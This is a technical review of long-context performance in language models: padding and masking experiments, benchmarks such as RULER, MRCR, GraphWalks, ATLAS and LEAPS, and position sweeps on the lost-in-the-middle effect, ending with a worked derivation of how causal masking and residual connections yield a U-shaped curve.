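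To measure how the jump itself affects accuracy, Liu's "visible-control protocol" compares masked filler with the same filler left visible. Each trial used the secret-code task and presented the evidence in four ways: alone, among neutral text, among the same neutral text masked, and among competing statements. The three padded versions were the same length and had the evidence in the same position. The neutral text was random numbers, random words or one repeated sentence.

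At 32,000 tokens, Qwen2.5-1.5B's accuracy was 96% to 99% with the neutral text visible and 48% to 54% with it masked. The evidence was equally far from the question in both cases, so distance can't explain the difference.

Liu also recorded the probability the model assigned to the correct code and expressed the loss in nats. A loss of 1 nat means the probability fell by a factor of about 2.7. With random numbers as filler, the median loss at 32,000 tokens was 0.004 nats when the numbers were visible, so the probability fell by less than half a percent. When the same numbers were masked, the loss was 1.20 nats, and the probability fell to roughly a third of its original value.

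Three of the other four models handled visible neutral text equally well up to 4,000 tokens, while the fourth, OLMo-2-1B, had an accuracy of 91% at 2,048 tokens. The harm from masking also varied, and was only 0.1 to 0.4 nats for Qwen2.5-0.5B. Even so, the large harm to Qwen2.5-1.5B shows that an accuracy drop under masking is not necessarily caused by the text's length.

### Competing statements and attention on the evidence

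Competing statements did far more damage. They had the same form as the evidence, with the noun drawn at random from a list of 51. Qwen2.5-1.5B's accuracy fell to between 11% and 21% at 8,000 to 32,000 tokens. At 32,000 tokens, the median drop in the right code's log-probability was 4.76 nats, which divides its probability by more than 100.

Nearly all of this loss came from statements that conflicted with the evidence about the same noun. For example, the evidence might give the river's code as 4821 while a conflicting statement gives it as 7310. In contexts of up to 2,048 tokens, the five models scored 97% to 100% with no conflicting statements and 25% to 52% with at least one. Even at a fixed length, more conflicting statements lowered accuracy further.

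These scores are a poor measure of how well a model finds evidence, because even a person who read every line perfectly would have to guess. A context of 32,768 tokens contained about 50 rival codes on average, and nothing in the wording marks one as correct. Statements about other nouns leave the question answerable, and they did little harm: their number explained at most 0.3% of the variation in loss. That figure comes from short contexts, because every context of 4,096 tokens or more contained at least one rival, so Liu could not separate the effects of the two kinds of statement there. The experiment clearly shows that contradictions hurt performance, but it does not determine how harmful text that merely resembles the evidence is in a long input.

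Liu measured the attention weight on the evidence, $a^*$, in each trial. Over 126,473 trials with contexts of 512 to 2,048 tokens, the logarithm of $1/a^*$ explained 35% to 58% of the variance in loss, depending on the model, while the logarithm of length explained 2% to 8%. From 8,000 to 32,000 tokens, the corresponding figures were 32% and 2% on Qwen2.5-1.5B, and 33% and 3% on Llama-3.2-3B. On Qwen2.5-1.5B, the loss stayed near zero until the weight fell to about 0.35 and then rose steeply.

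In contexts without contradictions, attention explained only 2% to 10% of the variance, although there was also little loss of accuracy to explain. The strong overall relation therefore depends heavily on the contrast between contexts with and without contradictions. This relation fits the theory of attention dilution, but Liu did not change attention while keeping the text fixed, so low attention to the evidence could accompany a wrong answer without causing it.

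### Neutral text around a retrieval task

Liu found that adding thousands of tokens of neutral text barely lowered accuracy at looking up a single statement in most of the small models he tested. This held up to 32,000 tokens for Qwen2.5-1.5B. Length alone therefore does not generally lower these models' accuracy on this task. However, the retrieval test covered only models with 3 billion parameters or fewer and one artificial task, in which the question repeats the wording of the evidence almost exactly.

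Results with real passages are less clear. Repantis, Gawde and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Semantic Competition from Context Length in RAG Reading*, gave two small models a question with 20 short excerpts, one of which contained the answer. In the hard version, the other 19 were the excerpts that a keyword search ranked as most relevant to the question. In the easier version, the researchers replaced 15 of these with lower-ranked excerpts and kept the length nearly constant at about 1,500 tokens.

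| Share of exactly correct answers | Phi-2 | Qwen2.5-1.5B |
|---|---|---|
| Only the excerpt with the answer | 52.5% | 51.5% |
| With 19 strong competitors | 24.5% | 22.0% |
| With 4 strong and 15 weaker competitors | 30.5% | 26.5% |

Weaker competitors raised accuracy at the same length, which confirms that content matters. But they recovered only about a fifth of the loss in Phi-2 and less in Qwen2.5-1.5B, where the 95% confidence interval for the gain ran from -0.5 to 9.5 points. With excerpts of 80 words instead of 50, Qwen2.5-1.5B had no gain in exact answers. The rest of the loss might come from the four strong competitors that remained, from competition among the weaker ones, or from length. A version with 19 excerpts of neutral text would help separate these causes, but Repantis and colleagues did not include one.

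### Neutral text around a reasoning task

Liu repeated the masking experiment on 1,000 MMLU questions with Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.2-3B, using Du and colleagues' layout. Accuracy fell by 11 to 18 points at 30,000 masked tokens, and the loss was significant at every length (paired McNemar tests, p ≤ 0.007). The original effect therefore reproduces in other models. Its cause remains uncertain, because Liu tested visible filler on MMLU only with Qwen2.5-1.5B and up to 4,096 tokens. In that test, masking lowered accuracy by 5.2 points and visible neutral text by only 1.6.

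The same test gives another reason to doubt the evidence from spaces placed before the problem, which had looked like the cleanest test of length. A long run of spaces can lower a model's accuracy far more than the same length of neutral text, as the 23-point loss at 4,096 tokens showed, although Liu found no such harm at 2,048.

There is still a case for a length effect in reasoning, because Du and colleagues also tested essays, which are visible text unrelated to the problems. Adding 7,500 tokens of essays lowered Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on MMLU by 21.4 points. Liu's neutral text lowered Qwen2.5-1.5B's accuracy by 1.6 points at about half that length. The two experiments differ in model, length and kind of text, and random words and repeated sentences may be easier to ignore than connected prose.

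Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs*, tested longer inputs, using visible prose as filler. They surrounded GSM8K problems with unrelated text from Wikipedia and news articles, keeping each problem and its question together. The table shows accuracy without filler and with about 64,000 tokens of it, on 50 problems per condition.

| Model | No filler | Prose before the problem | Prose on both sides |
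|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92% | 90% | 58% |
| MiMo-v2-Flash | 100% | 98% | 100% |
| GLM-4.7-FlashX | 96% | 86% | 72% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 96% | 98% | 96% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 92% | 98% | 96% |

Adding tens of thousands of tokens of ordinary prose to a school mathematics problem did not lower the accuracy of MiMo, DeepSeek or Kimi by more than chance could produce, whether the prose came before the problem or on both sides of it. Qwen2.5-7B did well with the problem at the end but lost 34 points with prose on both sides, and a second sample showed a similar gap. GLM-4.7-FlashX also did worse with prose on both sides. When a model loses accuracy in only one arrangement, the loss must depend on the problem's position as well as the input's length.

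The test has little power to detect small effects. With 50 problems, a score near 90% has a margin of error of about 8 points, so Zhang and colleagues could easily have missed a loss like the 7 points Llama-3.1-8B lost on GSM8K when spaces were added before the problem. They also never put filler between a problem and its question, the arrangement that caused the largest losses in Du and colleagues' tests. A user who states some facts early in a long document and asks about them at the end creates something closer to that arrangement.

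Filler can raise accuracy instead of lowering it when it comes after the question. In *Reading Between the Dots* (2026), models had to answer without reasoning in words, and filler between the question and the answer raised their accuracy. Kimi K2.5's accuracy on systems of equations rose from 28.7% to 39.2% when it wrote 25 dots before answering, and to 45.8% with 25 counting tokens. Filler before the question gave no such benefit, possibly because the causal mask allows only tokens after the question to attend to it and carry out further computation.

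School mathematics problems may also be too easy to show how much length lowers current models' accuracy. *Reasoning Shift* (2026) reports that four recent models performed 9% to 15% worse on IMOAnswerBench, a set of olympiad-level mathematics problems, when a long irrelevant input or another subtask accompanied the problem. The models' reasoning was also much shorter under these conditions.

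## Long-context benchmarks and how far current models hold up

Long-context benchmarks give many models the same tasks at a series of lengths, so researchers can compare the models and see which abilities fail first as inputs get longer. They are weaker evidence about causes than padding experiments, because the tasks in most of them also require more work at longer lengths. Padding experiments avoid this by keeping one problem fixed and changing the text around it.

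### What a benchmark requires of the model

Benchmarks with inputs of the same length can require very different work. The table gives a simplified sample item for each of five kinds of benchmark.

| What the model has to do | Sample item |
|---|---|
| Look up a fact by its wording | The text contains "The code for the north gate is 5093." What is the code for the north gate? |
| Look up a fact without shared words | The text contains "Marta's balcony overlooks the Eiffel Tower." Who lives in Paris? |
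| Tell similar items apart | In a long conversation, the user asks for a poem about rain eight times. Repeat the sixth poem. |
| Track a changing state | A ball is under cup 2. Thousands of lines each swap two cups. Where is the ball now? |
| Combine many facts | The text contains hundreds of product reviews. Which star rating is the rarest? |

The best benchmark is the one closest to the intended use. Someone searching contracts for a clause whose wording they know needs only literal lookup. An agent that edits the same files hundreds of times has to track their current state, and a high lookup score is weak evidence that it can.

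MRCR (multi-round co-reference resolution) tests whether a model can tell similar items apart. According to LLM Stats' *OpenAI-MRCR* page, the model receives a long synthetic conversation and has to return one particular instance of a repeated request. The eight-needle version has eight such instances, seven of them distractors. The question states which instance to return, so these distractors leave it answerable, unlike the rival codes in Liu's experiment.

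GraphWalks requires a model to combine many facts. The input is a long list of links between nodes, such as "A points to B". The model has to name every node that points to a given one, or search outward from a node for a stated number of steps. Its F1 score falls if it misses correct nodes or names wrong ones. If ten nodes are correct and a model names eight of them plus two wrong ones, its F1 is 0.8.

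### From needle-in-a-haystack to NoLiMa

Greg Kamradt published the needle-in-a-haystack test in 2023. He hid one sentence at various depths in a long text and asked the model about that sentence. The test requires literal lookup, and strong models soon scored close to 100%.

RULER (2024) added tasks with several needles, chains of linked facts and counting. According to Kutomanov's review of the results in *Instruction Capacity* (2026), almost all of the 17 models found a single needle without error, but their scores on the full set of tasks dropped sharply as inputs got longer. All of them had advertised windows of at least 32,000 tokens, but only about half still met RULER's threshold at that length. The threshold was 85.6%, the score of an older open model, Llama-2-7B, on inputs of 4,000 tokens. A model's *effective length* is the longest input at which it still meets such a threshold.

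NoLiMa (2025) removed the words that the question and the evidence had in common. Kutomanov reports that the 13 models tested all had advertised context windows of at least 128,000 tokens and did well on inputs shorter than 1,000 tokens. At 32,000 tokens, 11 of the 13 scored less than half their short-input scores. GPT-4o was one of the two exceptions, but its accuracy still fell from 99.3% to 69.7%. Chroma, a database company, later saw a similar tendency in tests of 18 models.

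### How the threshold changes the effective length

*LEAPS* (Yen, Mani and colleagues, 2026), which introduced the benchmark of the same name, also includes scores on older tests. These are its results for the instruction-tuned version of Gemma-4-31B, an open model from Google. The lookup row averages tasks from RULER and a similar test set, and MRCR here has four needles.

| Input tokens | 8,000 | 16,000 | 32,000 | 64,000 | 128,000 |
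|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup | 100.0 | 99.9 | 99.9 | 99.6 | 99.1 |
| MRCR | 91.1 | 73.8 | 71.7 | 64.7 | 62.8 |
| GraphWalks | 75.1 | 77.1 | 76.7 | 70.0 | 42.7 |

With a threshold of 90, Gemma's effective length is at least 128,000 tokens for lookup and 8,000 for MRCR, and it has no effective length for GraphWalks. Lowering the threshold to 70 raises the effective length to 32,000 for MRCR and 64,000 for GraphWalks. At 60, it is 128,000 for MRCR and still 64,000 for GraphWalks. The choice of threshold changes both the effective length and whether Gemma appears to hold up better on MRCR or GraphWalks.

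It can also change how models compare. The next table gives effective lengths on MRCR for Gemma and two other open models.

| Threshold | Gemma-4-31B | Kimi-Linear | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 8,000 | 32,000 | none |
| 80 | 8,000 | at least 128,000 | none |
| 70 | 32,000 | at least 128,000 | none |
| 60 | at least 128,000 | at least 128,000 | none |
| Half of the model's own score at 8,000 tokens | at least 128,000 | at least 128,000 | at least 128,000 |

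The three models look equal in the bottom row, although Llama scores 24.6 at 128,000 tokens and Kimi-Linear scores 81.5. Llama passes because it starts at only 38.3, so it needs only about 19.2 to keep half its score. This relative threshold measures how much a model's score drops, so checking whether the model is still good enough to use takes a fixed threshold.

Small score differences near a threshold can have too much effect on a model's effective length. Even with 300 right-or-wrong items at each length, a score of 71.7% would have a margin of error of about 5 points, which is enough to change Gemma's effective length when the threshold is 70. Plotting the scores at every length avoids this problem.

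### Retrieval and other abilities up to a million tokens

*ATLAS* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 26 models at eight lengths, doubling from 8,000 tokens to a million. It used eight-needle MRCR for retrieval, a synthetic version of OOLONG for counting and aggregation, and GraphWalks for multi-step reasoning. Four more tests covered question answering, learning from labelled examples, program code and memory of long conversations. Another two sets of questions used their own documents at their original lengths.

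ATLAS summarises each ability by the average height of its score curve:

$$\mathrm{AUC} = \frac{\sum_i (\ell_{i+1} - \ell_i)\,\dfrac{s_i + s_{i+1}}{2}}{\ell_{\max} - \ell_{\min}}$$

Here $s_i$ is the score at length $\ell_i$. For each pair of neighbouring lengths, the formula averages the two scores and weights the result by the number of tokens between them. Since the lengths double, the interval from 512,000 to a million tokens covers about half of the full range and so receives about half of the weight in the million-token figure.

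Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview's retrieval figure fell from 84.96 for the range up to 128,000 tokens to 49.67 for the range up to a million. Both are averages that start at 8,000 tokens, and neither is a score at the stated maximum. Subtracting the shorter range from the longer one gives the average for the part in between. In units of 1,024 tokens, the full range is 1,016 long and the shorter one 120, so the average between 128,000 tokens and a million is

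$$\frac{49.67 \times 1{,}016 - 84.96 \times 120}{896} \approx 45$$

The model therefore did worse on very long inputs than the published 49.67 suggests.

Retrieval and question answering declined most, with several models losing more than 40% of their score. GPT-5.2 lost 46% of its retrieval score and 59% of its question-answering score, and fell from fourth place overall to eighth when Huang and colleagues included the longer inputs. Other abilities declined much less. Gemini still scored 98.32 on learning from labelled examples over the full range, and most models lost little on code. A model's retrieval score didn't reliably predict its other scores. Kimi K2.6 scored only 35.58 on retrieval up to 128,000 tokens but 95.23 on learning from examples.

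Part of this decline comes from the test software, which cut out the middle of any input that exceeded a model's context window. Claude Opus 4.5 has a window of 200,000 tokens, and its overall score fell from 66.4 at 128,000 tokens to 54.4 at 256,000, the first length that didn't fit. A model can't find evidence that the software has removed, but it can still learn from the examples left at both ends. Truncation could therefore explain much of why scores fell more for some abilities than for others. GLM-5, for example, lost 81% on question answering but nothing on learning from examples. Truncation explains little of Gemini's retrieval loss, because that model accepts about a million tokens.

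**Reasoning models, which write out their reasoning before answering, lost less overall.** Eleven of the 15 reasoning configurations lost less than 25% of their overall score between the two ranges, while the non-reasoning configurations lost between 19.8% and 60.5%. Huang and colleagues call this a correlation, since reasoning models are also trained differently. Three models appear in the results both with and without reasoning, which allows a closer comparison. The table gives each overall score up to 128,000 tokens and up to a million, with the relative loss.

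| Model | With reasoning | Without reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B | 71.0 to 54.4 (23%) | 63.1 to 50.6 (20%) |
| Kimi K2.5 | 64.3 to 47.1 (27%) | 60.1 to 40.6 (32%) |
| GLM-5 | 64.3 to 44.3 (31%) | 49.5 to 37.3 (25%) |

Reasoning raised every score, but it reduced the relative loss only for Kimi. Reasoning models as a group lost less, though this may be mostly because they are newer and have larger context windows.

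The overall score also understates how much performance falls with length, because the two question sets with unchanged documents make up a third of it. Claude Opus 4.6 had the smallest overall loss, 8.5%, but it lost 12% to 13% on the tests whose length varied.

### Tracking a state and learning a pattern

Yen and colleagues found that lookup scores hardly fell with length, but retrieval scores did fall in ATLAS. The difference may come from the tasks. In the lookup tasks, a distinctive key identifies the evidence, whereas in MRCR the model must choose among near-identical items. Gemma's scores show both results.

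LEAPS covers two other abilities, with six datasets for each. One is state tracking, which means working out the final state after a long series of changes. In the cups dataset, the input describes 100 tables, each with five cups and three balls, and lists thousands of swaps. The task is to find where the three balls on one table end up. Other datasets involve tracking piles of coins, orders in a simulated market, or program files through a series of edits.

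Pattern learning means predicting something new from many past examples. For example, a model may have to use a chess player's earlier games to predict their next move in a position they have not faced before. Other datasets involve rock-paper-scissors players, a conference chair's taste in papers, market movements and news events.

The researchers tested 30 models with inputs of 8,000 to 128,000 tokens, and five commercial models at 512,000 as well. To average scores across datasets with different scales, they converted each score to the number of standard deviations above or below the dataset's mean over all models and lengths.

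| | 8,000 | 32,000 | 64,000 | 128,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **State tracking** | | | | |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2.07 | 1.45 | 1.34 | 1.28 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 2.04 | 1.18 | 1.00 | 0.52 |
| Simple guessing rule | -0.16 | -0.32 | -0.36 | -0.40 |
| **Pattern learning** | | | | |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1.59 | 1.52 | 1.38 | 1.24 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 1.51 | 1.41 | 1.60 | 1.17 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.42 | 0.38 | 0.55 | 0.40 |

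As inputs grew longer, state tracking fell steadily in nearly all models. Pattern learning rose at moderate lengths in some models, including Gemini 3.5 Flash and Gemma, and then fell. GPT-5.6 Sol showed no such peak, but at 128,000 tokens it was still slightly ahead of Gemini and well ahead of Gemma.

State-tracking accuracy can fall as inputs get longer even if the model processes each change as accurately as before. Suppose a model handles each swap correctly 99% of the time and any error makes the final answer wrong. It would be right 37% of the time after 100 relevant swaps and 13% after 200. Most of the pattern-learning tasks, by contrast, should get easier with more examples. A model that gets worse at predicting a player's chess moves after seeing more of that player's games is failing to use helpful information. The paper-ranking dataset is an exception, because the number of papers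 to rank also grows with the input.

At 512,000 tokens, the five commercial models found nearly everything in the lookup tasks. But on the cups, coins and simulated market tasks, they often did no better than a simple guessing rule, such as assuming each pile still has its original number of coins. Each dataset had only 50 items at this length, so differences between models are uncertain.

When Yen and colleagues rearranged the market orders to run from newest to oldest, scores mostly changed by less than 3 points. They take this as a sign that the models don't necessarily work through the events in sequence. Another possibility is that scores near the guessing level had little room to fall.

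**Written reasoning often lowered open models' scores.** Qwen3.5-35B and Nemotron-3-30B scored up to one standard deviation below their base versions, which answer directly and have not been trained as assistants. In one problem about swapped cups, a Qwen model went through the swaps one by one and ran out of output tokens before answering. In a market problem, GPT-OSS-120B applied a simple rule because it fitted two examples, and did not use the rest of the input.

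These models could write up to about 16,000 tokens of reasoning. Raising the limit from 8,000 to 16,000 sometimes helped, but scores levelled off between 16,000 and 32,000. With 128,000 tokens of input, the input and extra output together exceeded some models' context windows, which pushed their scores close to zero. ATLAS used each developer's recommended settings, and the different output limits may explain why reasoning looks more helpful in its results.

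### When longer inputs require more comparisons

For some questions, the work required grows much faster than the text. Finding one fact in 100 documents takes at most 100 checks, while finding every pair of documents that contradict each other can take 4,950. Singhal, Bertsch and colleagues (2026), in *No More Free Lunch*, classify tasks by how quickly the number of checks grows with the number of documents. A check is a question about a small, fixed amount of text, such as whether two claims contradict each other.

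Researchers examined 12 tasks of commonly used types, including OOLONG, and found that in all of them the number of checks grows only in proportion to the number of documents. They then assembled ten tasks in which it grows faster. In one, the model has to match a set of questions to a set of documents, and in another it has to restore the order of shuffled passages.

Singhal and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model, separately on each of the 22 tasks, with examples at every length they tested. As inputs grew from 2,000 to 32,000 tokens, the average score fell from 0.910 to 0.788 on the 12 slower-growing tasks and from 0.851 to 0.511 on the 10 faster-growing ones. Unfamiliar tasks or lengths can't explain these losses, because the training covered both.

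On ten of the tasks tested at 128,000 tokens, four times the longest training input, the model kept 28% to 100% of its 32,000-token score on the slower-growing tasks but only 4% to 14% on the faster-growing ones. A lookup test would therefore have been misleading about how well the training carried over to longer inputs.

Lookup tests can also miss accuracy losses from model designs that save computation. In block-sparse attention, the tokens of each document attend only to that document, so comparing documents is left to a small number of question and answer tokens that attend to everything. Relative to full attention, this design lowered accuracy very little on the slower-growing tasks, but on the faster-growing ones it lowered scores by 27% at 2,000 tokens and by 66% at 32,000.

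The main results come from a model with 4 billion parameters, so they don't predict how the largest models would score. The gap between full and block-sparse attention also appeared in two other model families, but only one pair of tasks was tested on them. Scores fall more steeply on pairwise tasks partly because those tasks require more work as the text grows, since a text 16 times as long contains roughly 256 times as many pairs.

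### Scores of the newest models

The strongest recent models have nearly solved MRCR. OpenAI published these eight-needle scores when it released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Each score is the model's best result at any level of reasoning effort.

| Input tokens | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| 256,000 to 512,000 | 91.5% | 100.0% |
| 512,000 to 1 million | 73.8% | 96.3% |

OpenAI has since replaced this model with GPT-6.2 Astra. In ATLAS, published only four months earlier, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview averaged about 45 on eight-needle MRCR with inputs between 128,000 and one million tokens. The settings and scoring may differ, but that is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

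GraphWalks appears to leave more room for improvement. On its outward search at a million tokens, Claude Fable 5 scored 79.4 and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 68.1, according to jc-aiwiki, an unofficial wiki that copies figures from Anthropic's system card. Both models are older than Claude Fable 5.2.

Neither ATLAS nor LEAPS includes GPT-6 Astra, any Fable model or Gemini 4, so their results may understate how well the best models now track state and learn patterns. A near-perfect MRCR score doesn't show that a model can do either, because the answer to every MRCR question is in the input and the model only has to find the right copy. GraphWalks requires several steps, but each step is simple and the input states every link outright.

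These scores don't cover several kinds of long-input work. MRCR and the memory test in ATLAS both use prepared transcripts, so they can't measure how a model copes with mistakes it made in earlier turns. Huang and colleagues tested only in English, and they left out long summaries because they found no reliable automatic way to score them.

The scores also don't measure what models can do with tools. Yen and colleagues told models not to rely on code for state tracking, although a short program can follow any number of cup swaps without error. In OpenAI's coding agent, GPT-6 Astra can keep notes and search earlier parts of a session that no longer fit in its window. Anthropic says that Fable 5 improves its work on long tasks by using its own notes. With such tools, a model might succeed at a task that it fails when it has to answer from a single long input.

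## Moving the evidence, and why the middle is used less

Zhang and colleagues placed each school mathematics problem in 64,000 tokens of unrelated prose. Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy was about 30 percentage points lower when the problem was in the middle than when it was at the end. The length was the same, so position caused the drop. A position sweep measures this effect by moving the evidence through a text of fixed length and recording accuracy at each position.

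### Running a position sweep

The experimenter moves the evidence to different places in the other text and changes nothing else, so every version has the same words and the same length. In the bakery problem, the sentences about the rolls could go before the fifty pages of minutes, a quarter of the way in, halfway, three quarters of the way in, or after the last page. They stay together as one block, and the question stays at the end. After running many such problems, the experimenter plots accuracy against depth, the share of the other text that comes before the evidence.

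Two extra conditions provide reference points for the curve. Giving the model only the evidence and the question shows roughly the best it can do, while leaving out the evidence shows how often it answers correctly from memory or by guessing.

Veseli, Chibane and colleagues (2025), in *Positional Biases Shift as Inputs Approach Context Window Limits*, turn the curve into three numbers:

$$\text{primacy} = a_F - a_M \qquad \text{recency} = a_L - a_M$$

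Here $a_F$, $a_M$ and $a_L$ are the accuracies with the evidence first, in the middle and last. If both differences are positive, their sum is the size of the lost-in-the-middle effect; otherwise the effect counts as zero. Rizwan, Salam and Uddin (2026), in *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?*, instead use the recency gap, which is the accuracy in the last quarter of the text minus the accuracy in the first quarter. It measures a preference for one end of the text, but it is zero for a perfectly symmetrical U-shaped curve, however far accuracy falls in the middle.

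When the question comes at the end, moving the evidence 1,000 tokens later also brings it 1,000 tokens closer to the question, so testing different evidence positions can't separate the effect of position from the effect of distance. Repeating the tests with the question first changes the distances but keeps the rest of the text in the same order.

### The 2023 experiments

The phrase "lost in the middle" comes from *Lost in the Middle* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2023). The researchers gave each model 2,655 questions that people had typed into Google. Each question came with 10, 20 or 30 short Wikipedia passages, exactly one of which contained the answer. The others were distractors, the passages without the answer that a search system ranked as most relevant. The researchers varied the position of the passage with the answer and counted a reply as correct if it contained an accepted answer.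 These are the accuracies with 20 passages, in percent.

| Model | No passages | Right one 1st | 5th | 10th | 15th | 20th | Only the right one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 56.1 | 75.8 | 57.2 | 53.8 | 55.4 | 63.2 | 88.3 |
| Claude-1.3 | 48.3 | 59.9 | 55.9 | 56.8 | 57.2 | 60.1 | 76.1 |
| MPT-30B-Instruct | 31.5 | 53.7 | 51.8 | 52.2 | 52.7 | 56.3 | 81.9 |
| LongChat-13B | 35.0 | 68.6 | 57.4 | 55.3 | 52.5 | 55.0 | 83.4 |

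GPT-3.5-Turbo did worse when the right passage was tenth of 20 than when it had no passages. The prompt included an instruction to use only the supplied passages, which may have kept the model from answering from memory. Even with the right passage in the best position, accuracy was 12.5 points lower than with that passage alone, so position accounts for only part of the drop in accuracy from adding the other 19 passages.

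The effect already varied between models in these first results. If the 1st, 10th and 20th places count as first, middle and last, GPT-3.5-Turbo has a primacy of 22.0 points and a recency of 9.4, which makes a lost-in-the-middle effect of 31.4. For Claude-1.3 the effect is 6.4. LongChat did 13 points worse at the 10th place than at the 1st. Its effect is still zero by this definition, because it did slightly worse at the end than in the middle.

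Liu and colleagues checked several other explanations. The models still did worse when the evidence was in the middle, both when the researchers replaced the distractors with random Wikipedia passages and when they put the passages in random order and mentioned this in the prompt. On a sample of 500 questions, GPT-4 was more accurate overall but had the same U-shaped curve.

A second task used almost no natural language. The input was a list of 75, 140 or 300 pairs of random identifiers, and the model was given one identifier and had to return its partner. Claude-1.3 was nearly perfect at every length. The 16,000-token version of GPT-3.5-Turbo fell to 45.6% accuracy with 300 pairs when the requested pair was in the worst position. When the researchers gave the identifier both before and after the list, the same model scored 100%.

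The causal mask can explain this improvement, since it keeps an identifier given only at the end from influencing how the model processes the pairs. But the same change barely affected the results with Wikipedia passages, so this effect of the mask can't be the whole reason for the loss there.

### How strong the effect is in newer models

Tests of models from 2025 and 2026 have produced accuracy curves of different shapes. In *Not All Needles Are Found*, Ebrahimzadeh and Salili (2026) inserted a paragraph of invented facts into text from Balzac's novels, testing ten depths at each of ten lengths up to each model's limit. Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3.2 found the facts almost perfectly at every depth, Gemini in texts of up to a million tokens. GPT-5 mini's accuracy dropped to about 80% when the facts were halfway through the text. Claude Haiku 4.5 had a clear U-shaped curve, and its accuracy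 on questions that required an inference fell to nearly 50% in the middle.

Instructions can make such a dip larger. GPT-5 mini's accuracy at finding facts in full-length inputs fell from 89% to 72% when the prompt also told it to say if the text lacked the answer. The failures clustered among facts in the middle and late parts of the text, and in many cases the model refused to give an answer that was there.

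Scattered evidence is a separate difficulty. Ebrahimzadeh and Salili also spread ten facts over the text in various patterns. GPT-5 mini found all ten when most were near the two ends and none when they clustered around the centre. The reported p-value of about 0.00001 was calculated as if the ten answers from each input were independent, but there was only one input per pattern. Claude Haiku 4.5 answered at most 20% of the inference questions correctly even when the facts were near the ends, so its difficulty wasn't limited to facts in the middle.

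**Some large recent models are still least accurate when the evidence is in the middle.** *General Decision Models* (2026) reports a U-shaped accuracy curve for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, GLM-5.3 and Jev, a model that chooses from a fixed set of answers. The inputs were only 4,000 to 16,000 tokens long, and Jev's accuracy was 80.4% when the evidence was in the middle fifth. The researchers grouped existing test items by where the evidence already was instead of moving it, so the five groups may also differ in other ways.

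Other sweeps found better performance at only one end of the input. In *How Good Are LLMs at Processing Tool Outputs?* (2025), models had to find one record in 80,000 tokens of structured data, and they did better when it came later. Performance varied between positions by 5% for GPT-4o and 75% for Mistral Large. *TimeStampEval* (2025), which tests searching a long text, found higher accuracy for earlier targets. With the question first, GPT-5 mini's accuracy was 95.0% for targets in the first third, 90.0% in the second and 63.3% in the last, while GPT-5 stayed above 93% throughout. *Context Shapes LLMs Retrieval-Augmented Fact-Checking Effectiveness* (2026) found that evidence at any depth helped Qwen3-32B judge claims, but other models made less use of it when it was away from the ends.

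Input length may explain some of the disagreement. *HELMET* (2024) placed evidence at six depths in texts of up to 128,000 tokens. In the longest texts, models often did better with evidence in the middle than at the start. Veseli and colleagues then tested six open models, with context windows of 8,000 to 128,000 tokens, on inputs that filled 6% to 100% of each window. The U-shaped pattern was strongest when the input filled no more than half the window. Beyond that, the advantage of the start faded while the advantage of the end remained, so accuracy rose as the evidence moved toward the end.

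The share of the context window that an input fills can't fully explain how position affects accuracy. In the 2023 experiments, 20 passages filled about 72% of GPT-3.5-Turbo's window and 18% of the 16,000-token version's, yet the two models' accuracies differed by at most 0.3 percentage points at every position. The two may have been nearly the same model with different limits. If so, the input lengths used in training could matter more than the limit the developer sets.

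**The effect is much larger when the surrounding text is similar to the problem.** Zhang and colleagues also surrounded mathematics problems with other mathematics problems, with or without worked solutions. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, when the problem moved from the end to the middle.

| Model | Among solved problems, 8,000 tokens | Among solved problems, 64,000 tokens | Among unsolved problems, 8,000 tokens |
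|---|---|---|---|
| MiMo-v2-Flash | -12 | -88 | -76 |
| MiMo-V2.5-Pro | -8 | -32 | -56 |
| GLM-4.7-FlashX | -12 | -34 | -26 |
| GLM-5.1 | 0 | +2 | -36 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0 | 0 | -14 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | -2 | -4 | -32 |
| Kimi K2.5 | +4 | -6 | -54 |
| Kimi K2.6 | +2 | +2 | -20 |

Each accuracy comes from 50 problems, so the smaller changes could be chance. The large ones are real, but this test measures something different from the 2023 experiments, in which Liu and colleagues moved only the evidence and kept the question at the end. Here the question moves too, and the model has to work out which of many problems to solve. When the problem was in the middle, 76% of the five older models' wrong answers matched the answer to a surrounding problem, compared with 22% when it was at the end. Repeating the problem at the end brought all nine models tested to within 4 points of their usual accuracy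 at 8,000 tokens. The models could evidently do the mathematics but had often answered the wrong question.

None of these sweeps includes GPT-6 Astra. It scored 100% on eight-needle MRCR between 256,000 and 512,000 tokens, so it showed no weak position in that kind of lookup, but it could still have one in tasks that require more reasoning.

### How causal masking and residual connections can produce a U

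One explanation for the U relies only on the transformer's structure. In a model with two attention layers and an input of three tokens, queries and keys are random before training, so on average each token spreads its attention evenly over itself and the tokens before it. After the first layer, the first token's vector contains only the first token. The second token's vector is half the first token and half the second, and the third token's vector is one third of each of the three tokens.

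In the second layer, the last token averages these three results:

$$\tfrac{1}{3}(1,\,0,\,0) + \tfrac{1}{3}\left(\tfrac{1}{2},\,\tfrac{1}{2},\,0\right) + \tfrac{1}{3}\left(\tfrac{1}{3},\,\tfrac{1}{3},\,\tfrac{1}{3}\right) \approx (0.611,\ 0.278,\ 0.111)$$

The last token now depends most on the first, because the first token reaches it both directly and through the other two. The causal mask causes this imbalance by stopping later tokens from influencing earlier ones.

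Residual connections keep part of each token's own vector. If every layer averages the attention result equally with the vector that went in, the first layer leaves the second token with shares of (0.25, 0.75, 0) and the third with (0.167, 0.167, 0.667). After the second layer, the last token's shares are

$$(0.319,\ 0.236,\ 0.444)$$

The middle token now has the smallest share, and the profile is a U.

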